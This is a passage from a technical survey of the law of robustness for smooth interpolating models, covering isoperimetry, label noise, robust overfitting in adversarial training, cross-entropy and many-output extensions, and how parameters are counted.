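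$$\text{expected loss on new data}-\text{training loss}\;\lesssim\;L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} .$$

The usual bound for a family with p parameters is of order √(p/n), which is meaningless when p exceeds n. The bound for smooth functions can be small even when p is much larger than n. With 10,000 coordinates per input, 100 parameters per data point and L = 1, the usual bound is √100 = 10, more than any loss could be, while the bound for smooth functions is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. In this reading, a smooth model with far fewer than nd parameters is too limited to memorize noise, and its training error is a fair guide to its error on new data.

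The law of robustness follows in one line. No function has an expected squared error below σ², so a training error of σ² − ε means a gap of at least ε. The gap is also at most of order L√(p/(nd)), and therefore

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The limit on the gap holds for any bounded loss that changes at a bounded rate with the output, not just squared error, so a training loss ε below the lowest possible expected loss implies the same lower bound on L. For example, with coin-toss labels and the absolute error |f(x) − y|, any prediction between −1 and 1 has an expected error of exactly 1, because its errors on the two labels, 1 − f(x) and 1 + f(x), average to 1. A model with an average training error of 0.5 therefore has a gap of at least 0.5, and L must be at least of order 0.5√(nd/p).

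More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, extend the first half of this argument to adversarial changes. If an attacker can move each input by a distance of at most ρ, the output moves by at most Lρ, and the worst-case training error of the model is at most

$$\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

On new data the worst-case error is still at least σ². With coin-toss labels, a training error of 0.25, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the attacked training error is at most 0.49, while the attacked error on new data is at least 1. So a model can be smooth and resist attacks at its training points without being accurate on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues obtain a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), which is only 1.1 in the running example. The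 bound does not depend on p, so it does not relate robust accuracy on new data to the size of the model.

### What the inequality gives in numbers

Peter gives a complete proof with every constant written out. For inputs with isoperimetry constant c, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function in the family that fits at least ε below the noise level has

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},\qquad Q=p\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{16}{\delta},$$

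provided that nε² is at least 4,096 log(16/δ). The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke has the same factor 1/512, a slightly different logarithm and a stricter condition on n.

Take p = n, the smallest size at which an exact fit is generally possible, and set ε = c = 1. Let the logarithm in Q be 20, which corresponds to a product WJ of about 10 million. The last term of Q is then negligible, and the inequality becomes

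$$L\ge\frac{1}{512}\sqrt{\frac{d}{20}} .$$

The right-hand side exceeds 1 only when d is above 20 × 512², or about 5.2 million. Below that dimension, the explicit inequality adds nothing for points on the unit sphere with ±1 labels, since any function that fits such data already has L of at least 1. For images with 200,000 coordinates, roughly the size of those in ImageNet, the bound is 0.2. The inequality does not apply to the running example, because the condition on n requires more than 11,000 points even for ε = 1 and a very weak guarantee. The formula would give 0.004 at p = 10,000, where the estimate without constants is 10.

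Most of this gap comes from convenient rounding in the proof, and Peter notes that the constants are not optimized. A fit below the noise level needs a correlation of nearly ε/2 with the noise, but after allowing for rounding and sampling error, the proof uses only ε/16. The last step makes the chance of a fit e^(−11Q) for each function on the list, although e^(−Q) would be enough. Correcting that step alone changes 512 to about 150 and lowers the critical dimension from 5.2 million to about 450,000. For exact fits to coin-toss labels, the short argument with one hard label per function gives a much better bound, with L of about √(nd/(4cQ)). With the same logarithm of 20, this exceeds 1 once the dimension reaches roughly 100.

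The logarithm is also an overestimate, because it counts functions that differ only slightly as separate chances to fit the data. Without sharper constants, nobody can use the inequality to calculate how many parameters a particular network needs. The theorem does establish that, at fixed L and ε, doubling the number of data points or dimensions roughly doubles the number of parameters required.

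## What the data distribution contributes: isoperimetry and dimension

In the inequality with explicit constants, the dimension appears only in the ratio d/c, where c is the isoperimetry constant. It comes from isoperimetry, which keeps a function with Lipschitz constant L within about L√(c/d) of its average at most inputs. So d/c is the effective dimension of the data, and a model with L of order 1 needs about n·d/c parameters. That count is nd, up to a constant, only if c stays bounded as d grows.

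The factor of d can disappear, for example when the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate instead of 1/d. The function that returns the first coordinate has L = 1 and variance 1, while Peter shows that isoperimetry limits the variance of any function with L = 1 to 4c/d. So c is at least d/4, the effective dimension is at most 4, and the requirement for L = 1 falls from nd to about 4n. Memorization is no easier, because only the unit of length has changed. In 100 dimensions two such points are typically 14 apart, and a slope of 1 is steep at that scale.

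### Distributions that concentrate

If x satisfies isoperimetry with constant c and a map G has Lipschitz constant L₀, then G(x) satisfies isoperimetry with constant cL₀², because for any f with Lipschitz constant L, f(G(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most L·L₀ as a function of x. Many examples follow from this, including the uniform distribution on a solid cube. A Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfies isoperimetry with c = 1. Passing each coordinate through its cumulative distribution function, scaled to give values between 0 and 1/√d, produces the uniform distribution on a cube of diameter 1. The slope of this map never exceeds 0.4, so the cube satisfies isoperimetry with c = 0.4² = 0.16.

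If the data are only the corners of the cube, like images whose pixels are all either black or white, rather than points throughout the solid cube, the effective dimension is at most of order √d. To see this, let f be the distance to the nearest corner with at most half of its coordinates at the upper end. About half of all corners have f = 0, but reaching one of them from a typical corner in the other half requires flipping of order √d coordinates, which is a distance of order d^(−1/4). So f varies by much more than 1/√d, even though it has L = 1.

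Strongly log-concave distributions also satisfy isoperimetry. Their density has the form $e^{-V(x)}$, where V curves upward by at least κd in every direction, and their constant is c = 1/κ. The Gaussian with variance 1/d is the case κ = 1. Another example from Bubeck and Sellke is the sum of a Gaussian and an independent random vector of small norm, so the theorem doesn't depend on exact symmetry.

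### Data on a curved surface

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension k is far smaller than the number of pixels.

In the simplest case, the data lie in a flat subspace. This happens if every input in the running example gets 9,900 extra zeros, for a total of 10,000 coordinates. The explicit sum of bumps still has to store only 100 numbers per point, so about 1,000,000 parameters are enough for a smooth fit, not 100 million. Isoperimetry accounts for this. The functions vary exactly as much as before, so c rises from about 1 to about 100, and d/c is still 100.

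For curved surfaces, Bubeck and Sellke use a theorem of Mikhail Gromov about Ricci curvature, which measures how strongly paths that start out parallel bend towards each other. On the k-dimensional unit sphere, it equals k − 1 in every direction. If the curvature of a compact k-dimensional manifold is at least κk everywhere, for some fixed κ > 0, then points spread uniformly over it concentrate as strongly as points on a sphere with that curvature. Their effective dimension is at least of order κk. The dimension of the surrounding space does not affect the bound, because a path along the surface is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so a function with Lipschitz constant L in the whole space changes no faster than L along the surface. The law becomes L ≳ √(nk/p), and a constant L requires about nk parameters.

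Positive curvature everywhere is a strong condition. For example, it excludes a long thin tube, where the position along the tube is a smooth function that varies widely across the data. The effective dimension of such data can be far below k, no matter how many dimensions the cross-section has.

Size matters as well as shape. Let the data lie on a sphere of radius r instead of 1. A function with slope L on the small sphere becomes a function with slope rL once the sphere is enlarged to radius 1, so the law gives rL ≳ √(nd/p), or

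$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{n\,(d/r^2)}{p}}.$$

This is the law for a unit sphere of dimension d/r². With r = 0.1, the 100 dimensions of the running example count as 10,000. No number of parameters allows an exact fit with L = 1, because points with opposite labels are at most 0.2 apart, which forces a slope of at least 10. The formula alone would require 100 million parameters for L = 1. The lower bound still reaches the unavoidable slope of 10 at nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke mention the effect because the clusters in real data may be much smaller than the distances between them. If attacks have a fixed size, small clusters make the problem harder than their intrinsic dimension suggests.

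### Clustered data

For clustered data, the theorem requires isoperimetry only within each component of a mixture, but it limits the number of components k. The later version of the theorem requires $10^4\,k\log(8k/\delta)\le n\varepsilon^2$. For n = 14 million data points, the size Bubeck and Sellke give for the image collection ImageNet, and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, this allows about 120 components when ε = 1 and only one when ε = 0.1.

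The constant is generous, but some limit of order n is unavoidable. Suppose the inputs come from 10n fixed positions, all at least 1 apart and equally likely. A model can place a bump of radius 1/2 at every position and adjust only the heights, which gives it 10n parameters and L = 2. About 90 percent of the data points are alone at their position, so the model fits their labels exactly, and with coin-toss labels the total training error is about 0.05. Every component here is a single point, which satisfies isoperimetry trivially, but 10n parameters are enough for a smooth fit in any dimension. The positions are fixed by the distribution rather than the sample, so the model doesn't need parameters to store them.

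Bubeck and Sellke assume one constant c for all mixture components, which in practice means the largest one. Peter replaces it with the average $\bar c=\sum_k\lambda_k c_k$, where λ_k is the share of component k. This works because the correlation between f and the label noise is a sum of independent terms, one per data point, so its variance is the sum of their variances. Each term's variance is proportional to the constant of the component its point came from, so a rare component with a large constant adds little to the total.

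Averaging c means averaging the reciprocals of the effective dimensions. If 99 percent of the data have effective dimension 1,000 and 1 percent have 10, the worst-case version treats all the data as 10-dimensional, while averaging gives an effective dimension of about 500. The theorem then requires about fifty times as many parameters for constant L as it does in the worst-case version. The averaged version requires that the label depend only on the input, not on the component it came from, and that the sample be large enough that the rare component is unlikely to be heavily overrepresented. In this example, 48 points satisfy the second requirement at δ = 0.01, although the condition on the number of components still applies.

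### Bounded data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. No two inputs are then more than 2 apart, so f(x) differs from its average by at most 2L. Using 2L where the original proof has L√(c/d), and leaving the rest of the proof as it is, they obtain

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}.$$

In the running example, this lower bound on L is about 1 at p = n = 10,000 and smaller for larger models. It adds nothing in these cases, because every exact fit has L of at least 1.

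A better proof along these lines wouldn't help much. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs between −1 and 1 already limit the variation of f, whatever its slope. On a ball of diameter 2, the limit that depends on L is stricter only if L is below 1. With isoperimetry it is stricter for all L up to √(d/c), and this is the range in which the law of robustness adds information. Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. A fit that is ε below the noise level needs p at least of order nε², up to logarithms, so ε√(n/p) is at most of order 1, up to logarithms.

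Wu and colleagues present their bound, which doesn't assume isoperimetry, as a proof of Conjecture 1 for weights of moderate size. But the conjectured bound is √(n/m), where m is the number of neurons. This equals √(nd/p), which is larger than their bound by a factor of √d. They also infer that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. This is true for some distributions, as the example with 10n fixed positions shows, but a weaker lower bound doesn't prove it for any particular distribution. For points on the sphere, the stronger bound rules it out.

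Their other theorem has no parameters in it at all. For any function whatsoever on the unit ball, in at least three dimensions,

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\,n^{1/d}.$$

The proof starts like the generalization argument for the law. A class can contain a function that fits the data to ε below the noise level only if the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least of order ε, apart from a term of order 1/√n. Here the class contains all functions with Lipschitz constant L, regardless of how many parameters they have.

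These functions can be counted to accuracy u by dividing the ball into about (L/u)^d cells of width about u/L. A function can change only by a small step up or down between neighboring cells, so the logarithm of the covering number is also about (L/u)^d. When this logarithm is well below n, the class is too small to match n random signs. The logarithm reaches n when u is L/n^(1/d), so the functions can fit noise only up to about that size. A standard integral over all scales confirms that the Rademacher complexity is of order L/n^(1/d).

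The result is consistent with how far apart data points can be. In a d-dimensional ball, n points can be about n^(−1/d) apart, but not much further, and fitting opposite labels at that distance requires a slope of about n^(1/d). With 10,000 points in three dimensions, the required slope is 21.5, whatever the size of the model. In the running example, which has 100 dimensions, it is 10,000^(1/100), or 1.10. Raising it to 2 in that many dimensions would take about 10³⁰ data points.

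### Heavier tails

Some distributions don't satisfy isoperimetry but still concentrate, with heavier tails than a Gaussian. If a distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality, the variance of every function is at most a constant times its average squared slope, divided by d. The probability that an L-Lipschitz function deviates from its mean by t then falls off like exp(−t√d/L) instead of exp(−t²d/L²), up to constants. One example is a distribution with independent Laplace coordinates, whose densities fall off exponentially on both sides of zero.

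The coin-toss argument then gives a weaker bound. A fixed function with slope L matches the hard label at one point with probability about exp(−√d/L), and at all n points with probability about exp(−n√d/L). A family with p parameters therefore contains a fit only if L is at least of order n√d/p, the bound Bubeck and Sellke state for this case. The table compares the bounds for exact fits in the running example, omitting constants and logarithms.

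| Assumption on the inputs | Lower bound on L | p = 10,000 | p = 100,000 | Parameters at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 10 | 3.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Bounded | √(n/p) | 1 | 0.3 | 10,000 |
| Bounded, any function | n^(1/d) | 1.1 | 1.1 | independent of p |

Peter recovers the full rate √(nd/p) for exponential tails, with the same constant of 1/512, but only for models of limited size. The sum of n independent terms with exponential tails behaves like a Gaussian for moderate deviations and has a heavier tail only beyond them. The proof has to show that each function fits the data with probability less than e^(−Q), where Q is a small term plus p times the logarithmic factor. Even with the heavier tail, the probability is small enough as long as Q ≤ 61n. If the logarithmic factor is 20, p can be at most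 about 3n, or 30,000 in the running example.

This result covers log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms, including the uniform distribution on any convex body. If the variance in every direction is at most κ/d, then c is at most of order κ log d. The factor log d comes from Bo'az Klartag's 2023 bound for general log-concave distributions. It disappears for distributions with independent coordinates, strongly log-concave distributions, and uniform distributions on balls and ellipsoids.

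The cap on p matters because proving that a smooth fit needs about nd parameters requires showing that no smaller model has constant L, including models above the cap. Peter's theorem shows this only up to about 3n parameters, and a lower bound for small models doesn't carry over to larger ones, which may contain smoother functions. Above the cap, the only remaining bound is n√d/p, which falls to 1 at p = n√d. For data with exponential tails, the proven requirement for constant L is therefore about n√d parameters. In the running example, the claim is unproven for models with between 100,000 and 1,000,000 parameters.

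Some cap is necessary. Peter constructs Laplace data and a family of functions that, once Q exceeds about 2²⁸n, contains fits with L of order n√d/Q, below what the full rate would allow. Each candidate function depends on a different coordinate, and among exponentially many candidates, one happens to have large values with the right signs at all n points. The construction needs the dimension d to be exponential in Q, and Peter leaves open whether the same happens when d is only a fixed power of n and Q.

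### Dependent data

The theorem also assumes independent data points, which excludes successive frames of a video. Peter extends it to inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the past only through the one before it. The rate is still √(nd/p). The dependence between inputs affects the result through the spectral gap γ, a number between 0 and 1 that equals 1 for independent data. Its reciprocal is roughly the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of its starting state.

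Here the cap is much tighter. The proof has to control how much every candidate function varies along the actual sequence of inputs, for all candidates at once, and this works only for

$$Q\;\le\;\frac{n\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma}}{2{,}709}.$$

Peter shows that a fit ε below the noise level is very unlikely unless Q exceeds nε²/1,024. Both conditions can hold only if γ is greater than 7ε². Since γ is at most 1, ε must be below 0.38, so the theorem doesn't cover exact fits to coin-toss labels, where ε = 1. For fits closer to the noise level, it shows that models under the cap have L of order at least √(εd). It doesn't exclude a constant L for models with n or 10n parameters, so a requirement of order nd is also unproven for dependent data.

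### Whether images concentrate

Isoperimetry is a condition on all Lipschitz functions, so no finite set of measurements can confirm it for photographs. But the variance of a single function is enough to put an upper bound on the effective dimension, d/c. A function with L = 1 has variance at most 4c/d, so d/c is at most 4 divided by that variance. For example, for images of 10,000 pixels scaled to a typical vector length of 1, the sum of the pixel values divided by 100 measures overall brightness and has L = 1. If its standard deviation across images were 0.2, the effective dimension would be at most 4/0.04 = 100.

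Mixtures can partly solve this problem. Splitting the images into about 35 components by brightness would reduce the variation within each component to about 0.01, which is what isoperimetry in 10,000 dimensions allows. But splitting along two directions that vary as much as brightness would take more than 1,200 components, and three would take more than 40,000, while the theorem allows about 120 for 14 million images. Photographs differ in coarse layout as well as in brightness, so an effective dimension close to the number of pixels is implausible. Bubeck and Sellke expect it to be much lower.

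von Berg and colleagues tested the role of isoperimetry on synthetic data. They drew Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions with increasing variance and trained four-layer networks, between 128 and 2,048 neurons wide, on a linear classification task until all of them reached 99 percent training accuracy. They then measured class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the network labels differently. At small variances, where c is of order 1, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it did for their networks trained on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. At larger variances it rose and fell irregularly, and the widest networks became less stable.

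They read this as a sign that extra width helps only when the isoperimetry constant is moderate, and add that confirming it would take more widths and more complex data. The experiment is weak evidence even for that, because a Gaussian with a larger variance is the same distribution in different units, and shrinking a network's first-layer weights can undo the change. The same classifiers are available at every variance, with all distances rescaled, so the different behaviour probably comes from training on larger inputs rather than from data that concentrate less. A more direct test would keep the overall scale fixed and change the distribution's shape, for instance by moving variance from many directions into a few.

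## Why the theorem needs noisy labels, and which losses it covers

The theorem's remaining condition on the data is that the labels are noisy. The theorem bounds L only for models whose training error is at most σ² − ε. If σ² is zero, no model qualifies, because its training error would have to be negative. Suppose the label in the running example is the first coordinate of the input instead of a coin toss. The linear function f(x) = x₁ then fits all 10,000 points exactly with L = 1, and a linear model has only 100 parameters, although nd is 1,000,000. Bubeck and Sellke explain that they require noise because without it the family may contain a smooth function that fits perfectly, so no lower bound on the family's size can hold.

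The number of parameters required also falls gradually as the noise decreases. An exact fit has ε = σ², which turns the bound (ε/σ)√(nd/p) into σ√(nd/p), so a fit with L = 1 needs about σ²nd parameters. If the true labels are ±1 and each one is flipped with probability η, then σ² = 4η(1 − η). With 3 percent of the labels flipped, σ² is 0.12, and the number of parameters required in the running example falls from 1,000,000 to about 120,000.

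### What counts as noise

σ² measures how much the label varies for a given input. Annotators' random slips add to it, and so does real ambiguity, as when a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse on a desk and annotators could reasonably choose either label. A systematic mistake, such as every annotator calling every weasel a ferret, doesn't add to σ² because the label is still a function of the image. Patterns that are too complicated for a particular model don't add to it either.

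Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest reading σ² more broadly, as the error that reasonably good models make on new data, which is a couple of percent for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The theorem doesn't cover this reading, because some of those errors are on images whose label is certain but hard to predict. Bubeck and Sellke believe versions of the law may hold without noise, but they expect the proofs to require analyzing how models learn, not just which functions they can represent.

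Some noiseless labels are as hard to fit as noisy ones. For example, a coin toss could fix the label of every possible input before anyone collects data. Then σ² is zero, because a repeated input would get the same label. But if no input occurs twice, the training labels have the same distribution as in the running example, so the law's conclusion holds for nearly all such assignments. The exceptions are labels that a small smooth model happens to match, such as x₁, and real labels may be partly of this kind.

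Standard image collections contain many wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) combined an algorithm that flags suspicious labels with human checks, and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 percent across ten test sets. Estimates for ImageNet are higher. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set of its 1,000-class version in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the images fit more than one class, and 3.8 percent show no object from any class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an earlier estimate that about 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

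Label errors are especially common among the images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that are hard for classifiers. Of the images that come from ImageNet and have a settled new annotation, 32 percent had no correct label. Some of the error that Bubeck and Sellke's broader reading counts as noise is therefore also noise in the strict sense.

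If wrong labels were random flips between two classes, an error rate of 3.3 percent would give a σ² of 0.13, and 12 percent would give 0.42. These conversions are rough because the counts don't separate random errors from systematic ones, and because they come from test and validation sets, while the theorem concerns training labels.

### Stopping at the noise level

The theorem does not apply to a model whose training error stays at σ². Suppose the labels in the running example are +1 with probability (1 + x₁)/2 and −1 otherwise. The average label at x is then x₁, and σ² is 0.99. The function f(x) = x₁ has a training error of about 0.99 with L = 1 and 100 parameters. Reducing the training error to zero at the same L would take about a million parameters.

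Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest that early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the noise, could make large models unnecessary. They consider this confirmed by *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), in which Rice, Wong and Kolter studied networks during adversarial training. At each step of this training, an attack called projected gradient descent starts from a small random change to each training image. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, cutting the change back whenever it exceeds a set limit. The network then trains on the altered images with their original labels.

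In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, even after the network has fitted all the data. Rice and colleagues found that error on attacked test images reaches a minimum and then rises, while error on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the minimum came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. The table gives the percentage of attacked test images that the networks misclassified, for attacks that limit either the change in each pixel value or the total length of the change.

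| Image collection | Pixel limit: lowest | Pixel limit: end of training | Length limit: lowest | Length limit: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

When stopped at its minimum test error, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that had reported an error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10. The lowest values are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to find the minimum. Weight penalties and most kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network did not remove the effect.

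This is weaker confirmation than Bubeck and Sellke suggest. Rice and colleagues stopped training where the test error under attack was lowest, not at an estimate of the noise level, and they didn't measure the Lipschitz constant L. Their results show that fitting the training data more closely can reduce robustness, but they don't show that label noise is the reason.

Later work offers an explanation based on noise. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), changing an image can change the probabilities of its possible labels, but adversarial training keeps the old label, which creates label noise. Correcting the labels of the altered images reduced robust overfitting. This noise should grow with the size of the change. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found no robust overfitting when the allowed changes were small, and *Identifying and Understanding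 Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that it worsened as the limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255 per pixel. The theorem doesn't cover this noise, because the altered images depend on the network and are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Another explanation is that the training objective causes robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses an attack that directly seeks a wrong classification instead of maximizing the loss that the network minimizes, and robust overfitting disappeared in the experiments. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of ordinary adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve.

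### Noise as a cause of adversarial errors

Other theorems connect fitted noise to adversarial errors directly, without using L. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, consider data concentrated in small balls, each containing only one true class. In the simplest case there are N equally likely balls of radius r, and each training label is flipped with probability η. Once

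$$n\ge\frac{N}{\eta}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

every ball contains a mislabelled training point with probability at least 1 − δ. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that point, which lies within 2r of every other input in the ball. With 100 balls, 1 percent of labels flipped and δ = 0.01, about 92,000 data points are enough to make every input vulnerable.

When the data are this dense, no model can fit the noise robustly, however many parameters it has, because the mislabeled training point is itself the adversarial example.

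*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumption of pure balls. Let N now be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If n is at least (8N/η) log(2N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for any classifier that fits all the labels, at least a quarter of new inputs have an adversarial example within distance r. But N grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, while experiments show the effect with 50,000.

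They also show that no general theorem can do much better. On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with d and still have almost no adversarial errors within any distance below 1/4. With points like those in the running example, a classifier could be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves, and fewer than one new input in 10⁵⁰ would lie within 1/4 of any of them.

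The failures of real networks must therefore depend on which of the possible fits training finds. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for two-layer networks with m neurons, an amount of data polynomial in m and d, divided by η, is enough to guarantee vulnerability. A proof would link noise and network size to adversarial errors, as the law of robustness links them to L.

Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues suggest that label noise is one cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples, but not the only one. Networks trained to fit flipped labels on MNIST became more vulnerable as the share of flipped labels grew. MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain wrong labels already, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of these, along with unusual images that had correct labels. Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues also blame ordinary training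 for favouring overly simple boundaries between classes.

The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9 percent of them wrong, and compared them with networks trained on the same share of random errors. The random errors reduced robustness more, and the networks that fitted the human errors were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels. Human annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others nearby. The bound in the law of robustness depends on noise only through σ² and ε, so it can be nearly the same for both kinds of error even when their effects on adversarial accuracy differ widely.

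#### Interpolation without noise

Fitting the data exactly can also hurt when the labels have no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study labels of the form y = θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector of length 1 and the inputs x are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. With more dimensions than data points, many linear functions fit exactly, and gradient descent finds the one with the shortest weight vector. The attacker may move an input only at right angles to θ, which leaves the true label unchanged.

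For d = 8n and moves of length up to 0.4, their formulas give the shortest exact fit an expected squared error of 0.875 without attacks and 1.09 with them. Always answering zero gives an error of 1 in both cases, so it does better than the exact fit under attack. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, improves on the exact fit because it shrinks the components at right angles to θ faster than the useful component along θ. In a similar experiment with neural networks, Donhauser and colleagues removed doubtful examples from a set of images of the digits 1 and 3 and found that early stopping still improved robust accuracy.

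The law of robustness cannot explain the linear case. The exact fit is less steep than the true function, with a Lipschitz constant L of about 0.35 compared with 1, and it is vulnerable because some of its slope points in the wrong directions. A benefit from early stopping is therefore not evidence that a model had been fitting label noise.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

The theorem measures the fit by squared error, but most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Bubeck and Sellke's argument through Rademacher complexity covers other losses for models with a single output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the original proof to models with K outputs and to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a differentiable,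 strictly convex function φ:

$$D_\varphi(y,\hat y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(\hat y)-\nabla\varphi(\hat y)\cdot(y-\hat y).$$

The Bregman divergence is the height of φ at the label y above the plane tangent to its graph at the prediction ŷ. If φ is the squared length of a vector, the divergence is squared error. If φ(y) = Σ yⱼ log yⱼ and the label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the divergence is cross-entropy.

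The best prediction at x is the average label g(x) for every Bregman divergence and essentially no other loss. The noise level is then the expected loss of g, regardless of the model family. For cross-entropy, it equals the conditional entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. With two classes and 12 percent of labels flipped at random, the conditional entropy is 0.37, so a model with a lower training loss has fitted some of the noise.

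The proof splits the loss at a data point in the same way as the squared error. With z = y − g(x) for the noise,

$$D_\varphi(y,f(x)) = D_\varphi(g(x),f(x)) + D_\varphi(y,g(x)) + z\cdot\big(\nabla\varphi(g(x))-\nabla\varphi(f(x))\big).$$

As before, the first term, the bias of the model, is never negative and the second averages to the noise level, so a training loss ε below that level requires the noise to correlate with ∇φ(f(x)). If f is smooth and ∇φ changes at a bounded rate, each coordinate of ∇φ(f(x)) is smooth too. The rest of the original proof then applies to each coordinate and gives, up to constants and logarithms,

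$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The factor 1/K appears because the correlation is a sum over K outputs, and the proof uses only that some output must contribute at least ε/K.

For cross-entropy, Das and colleagues bound the L of the raw scores, which the network's last step converts into probabilities. They assume that the scores are bounded and that every label has at least a fixed probability α at every input. Even a clear picture of a cat must have some chance of being labeled "truck". This chance can be tiny, because the required amount of data grows only with a power of log(1/α). The required data also grows as K³, where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, K³ is a billion, well above the 14 million images in ImageNet, so the theorem does not cover the largest standard classification task.

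### Models with many outputs

Peter obtains a better dependence on K for squared error, with labels and outputs in the unit ball. The proof measures smoothness by

$$L_F=\sqrt{L_1^2+\dots+L_K^2},$$

where Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the j-th output. It adds up the variances of the outputs instead of treating each output separately, and this gives L_F the same lower bound as a model with one output, with no factor of K. Since L_F is at most √K times L, the bound on L itself loses a factor of √K. The required amount of data no longer depends on K.

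If the noise is independent of the input, even that loss disappears. For any fixed noise vector z, the product z·f(x) is a single smooth function of x, so the argument for one output applies directly. Class labels rarely meet this condition, because their noise is the label minus the vector of class probabilities, and its possible values change with those probabilities. The noise is independent of the input only if every input has the same class probabilities, as with coin tosses. The table compares the results for ten outputs and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

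| Result | Losses | Lower bound on L | Parameters required for L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Bregman divergences, including cross-entropy | (ε/K)√(nd/p) | nd/100 |
| Peter, any noise | Squared error | (ε/√K)√(nd/p) | nd/10 |
| Peter, noise independent of the input | Squared error | ε√(nd/p) | nd |

It is an open question whether a smooth fit needs fewer parameters when there are many outputs, or whether the factor √K only reflects the method of proof. Peter constructs fits for which L_F is exactly √K times L, but their L is still well above the lower bound. An example that reached the bound would need noise that depends on the input.

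## What counts as a parameter: weight size, depth and sparsity

The general theorem measures the size of a family of functions by a term like p·log(48WJ/ε), where W is the range of the parameters and J is the output's sensitivity to them. The parameter count p is therefore a fair summary of size only if W and J are not enormous, and it is uninformative if they have no limit.

Bubeck and Sellke show this with a family of functions that has a single parameter, a. For any small error, a finite list of functions can approximate, to within that error, every function on the unit ball with values between −1 and 1 and a given Lipschitz constant L. The parameter a selects the a-th function on the list, or a blend of two neighbours when a is not a whole number. The list contains a smooth fit to every data set that has one, so p = 1 is enough for L of about 2 in the running example.

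The law survives if one counts digits. With L = 2, the estimate for a fixed list of N functions requires log N to be at least 62,500, so a must be able to take values with about 27,000 decimal digits. An ordinary network spreads its information over many numbers of limited precision, and only then is the number of parameters a good measure of how much it can store. (Deep networks that memorize n points with about √n parameters also rely on long weights, with many labels packed into the digits of each.)

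### A three-layer network with one parameter

A list of functions is not a neural network, so Bubeck and Sellke also built a counterexample with three layers:

1. Divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the d coordinates, leaving out thin strips where some coordinate is within 1/(100d^(3/2)) of zero. The strips cover at most a tenth of the sphere.
2. Draw at most 2^d/100 random data points. With high probability, at least three quarters of them lie outside the strips and alone in their cells, so a function that gives each cell the right sign fits all of these.
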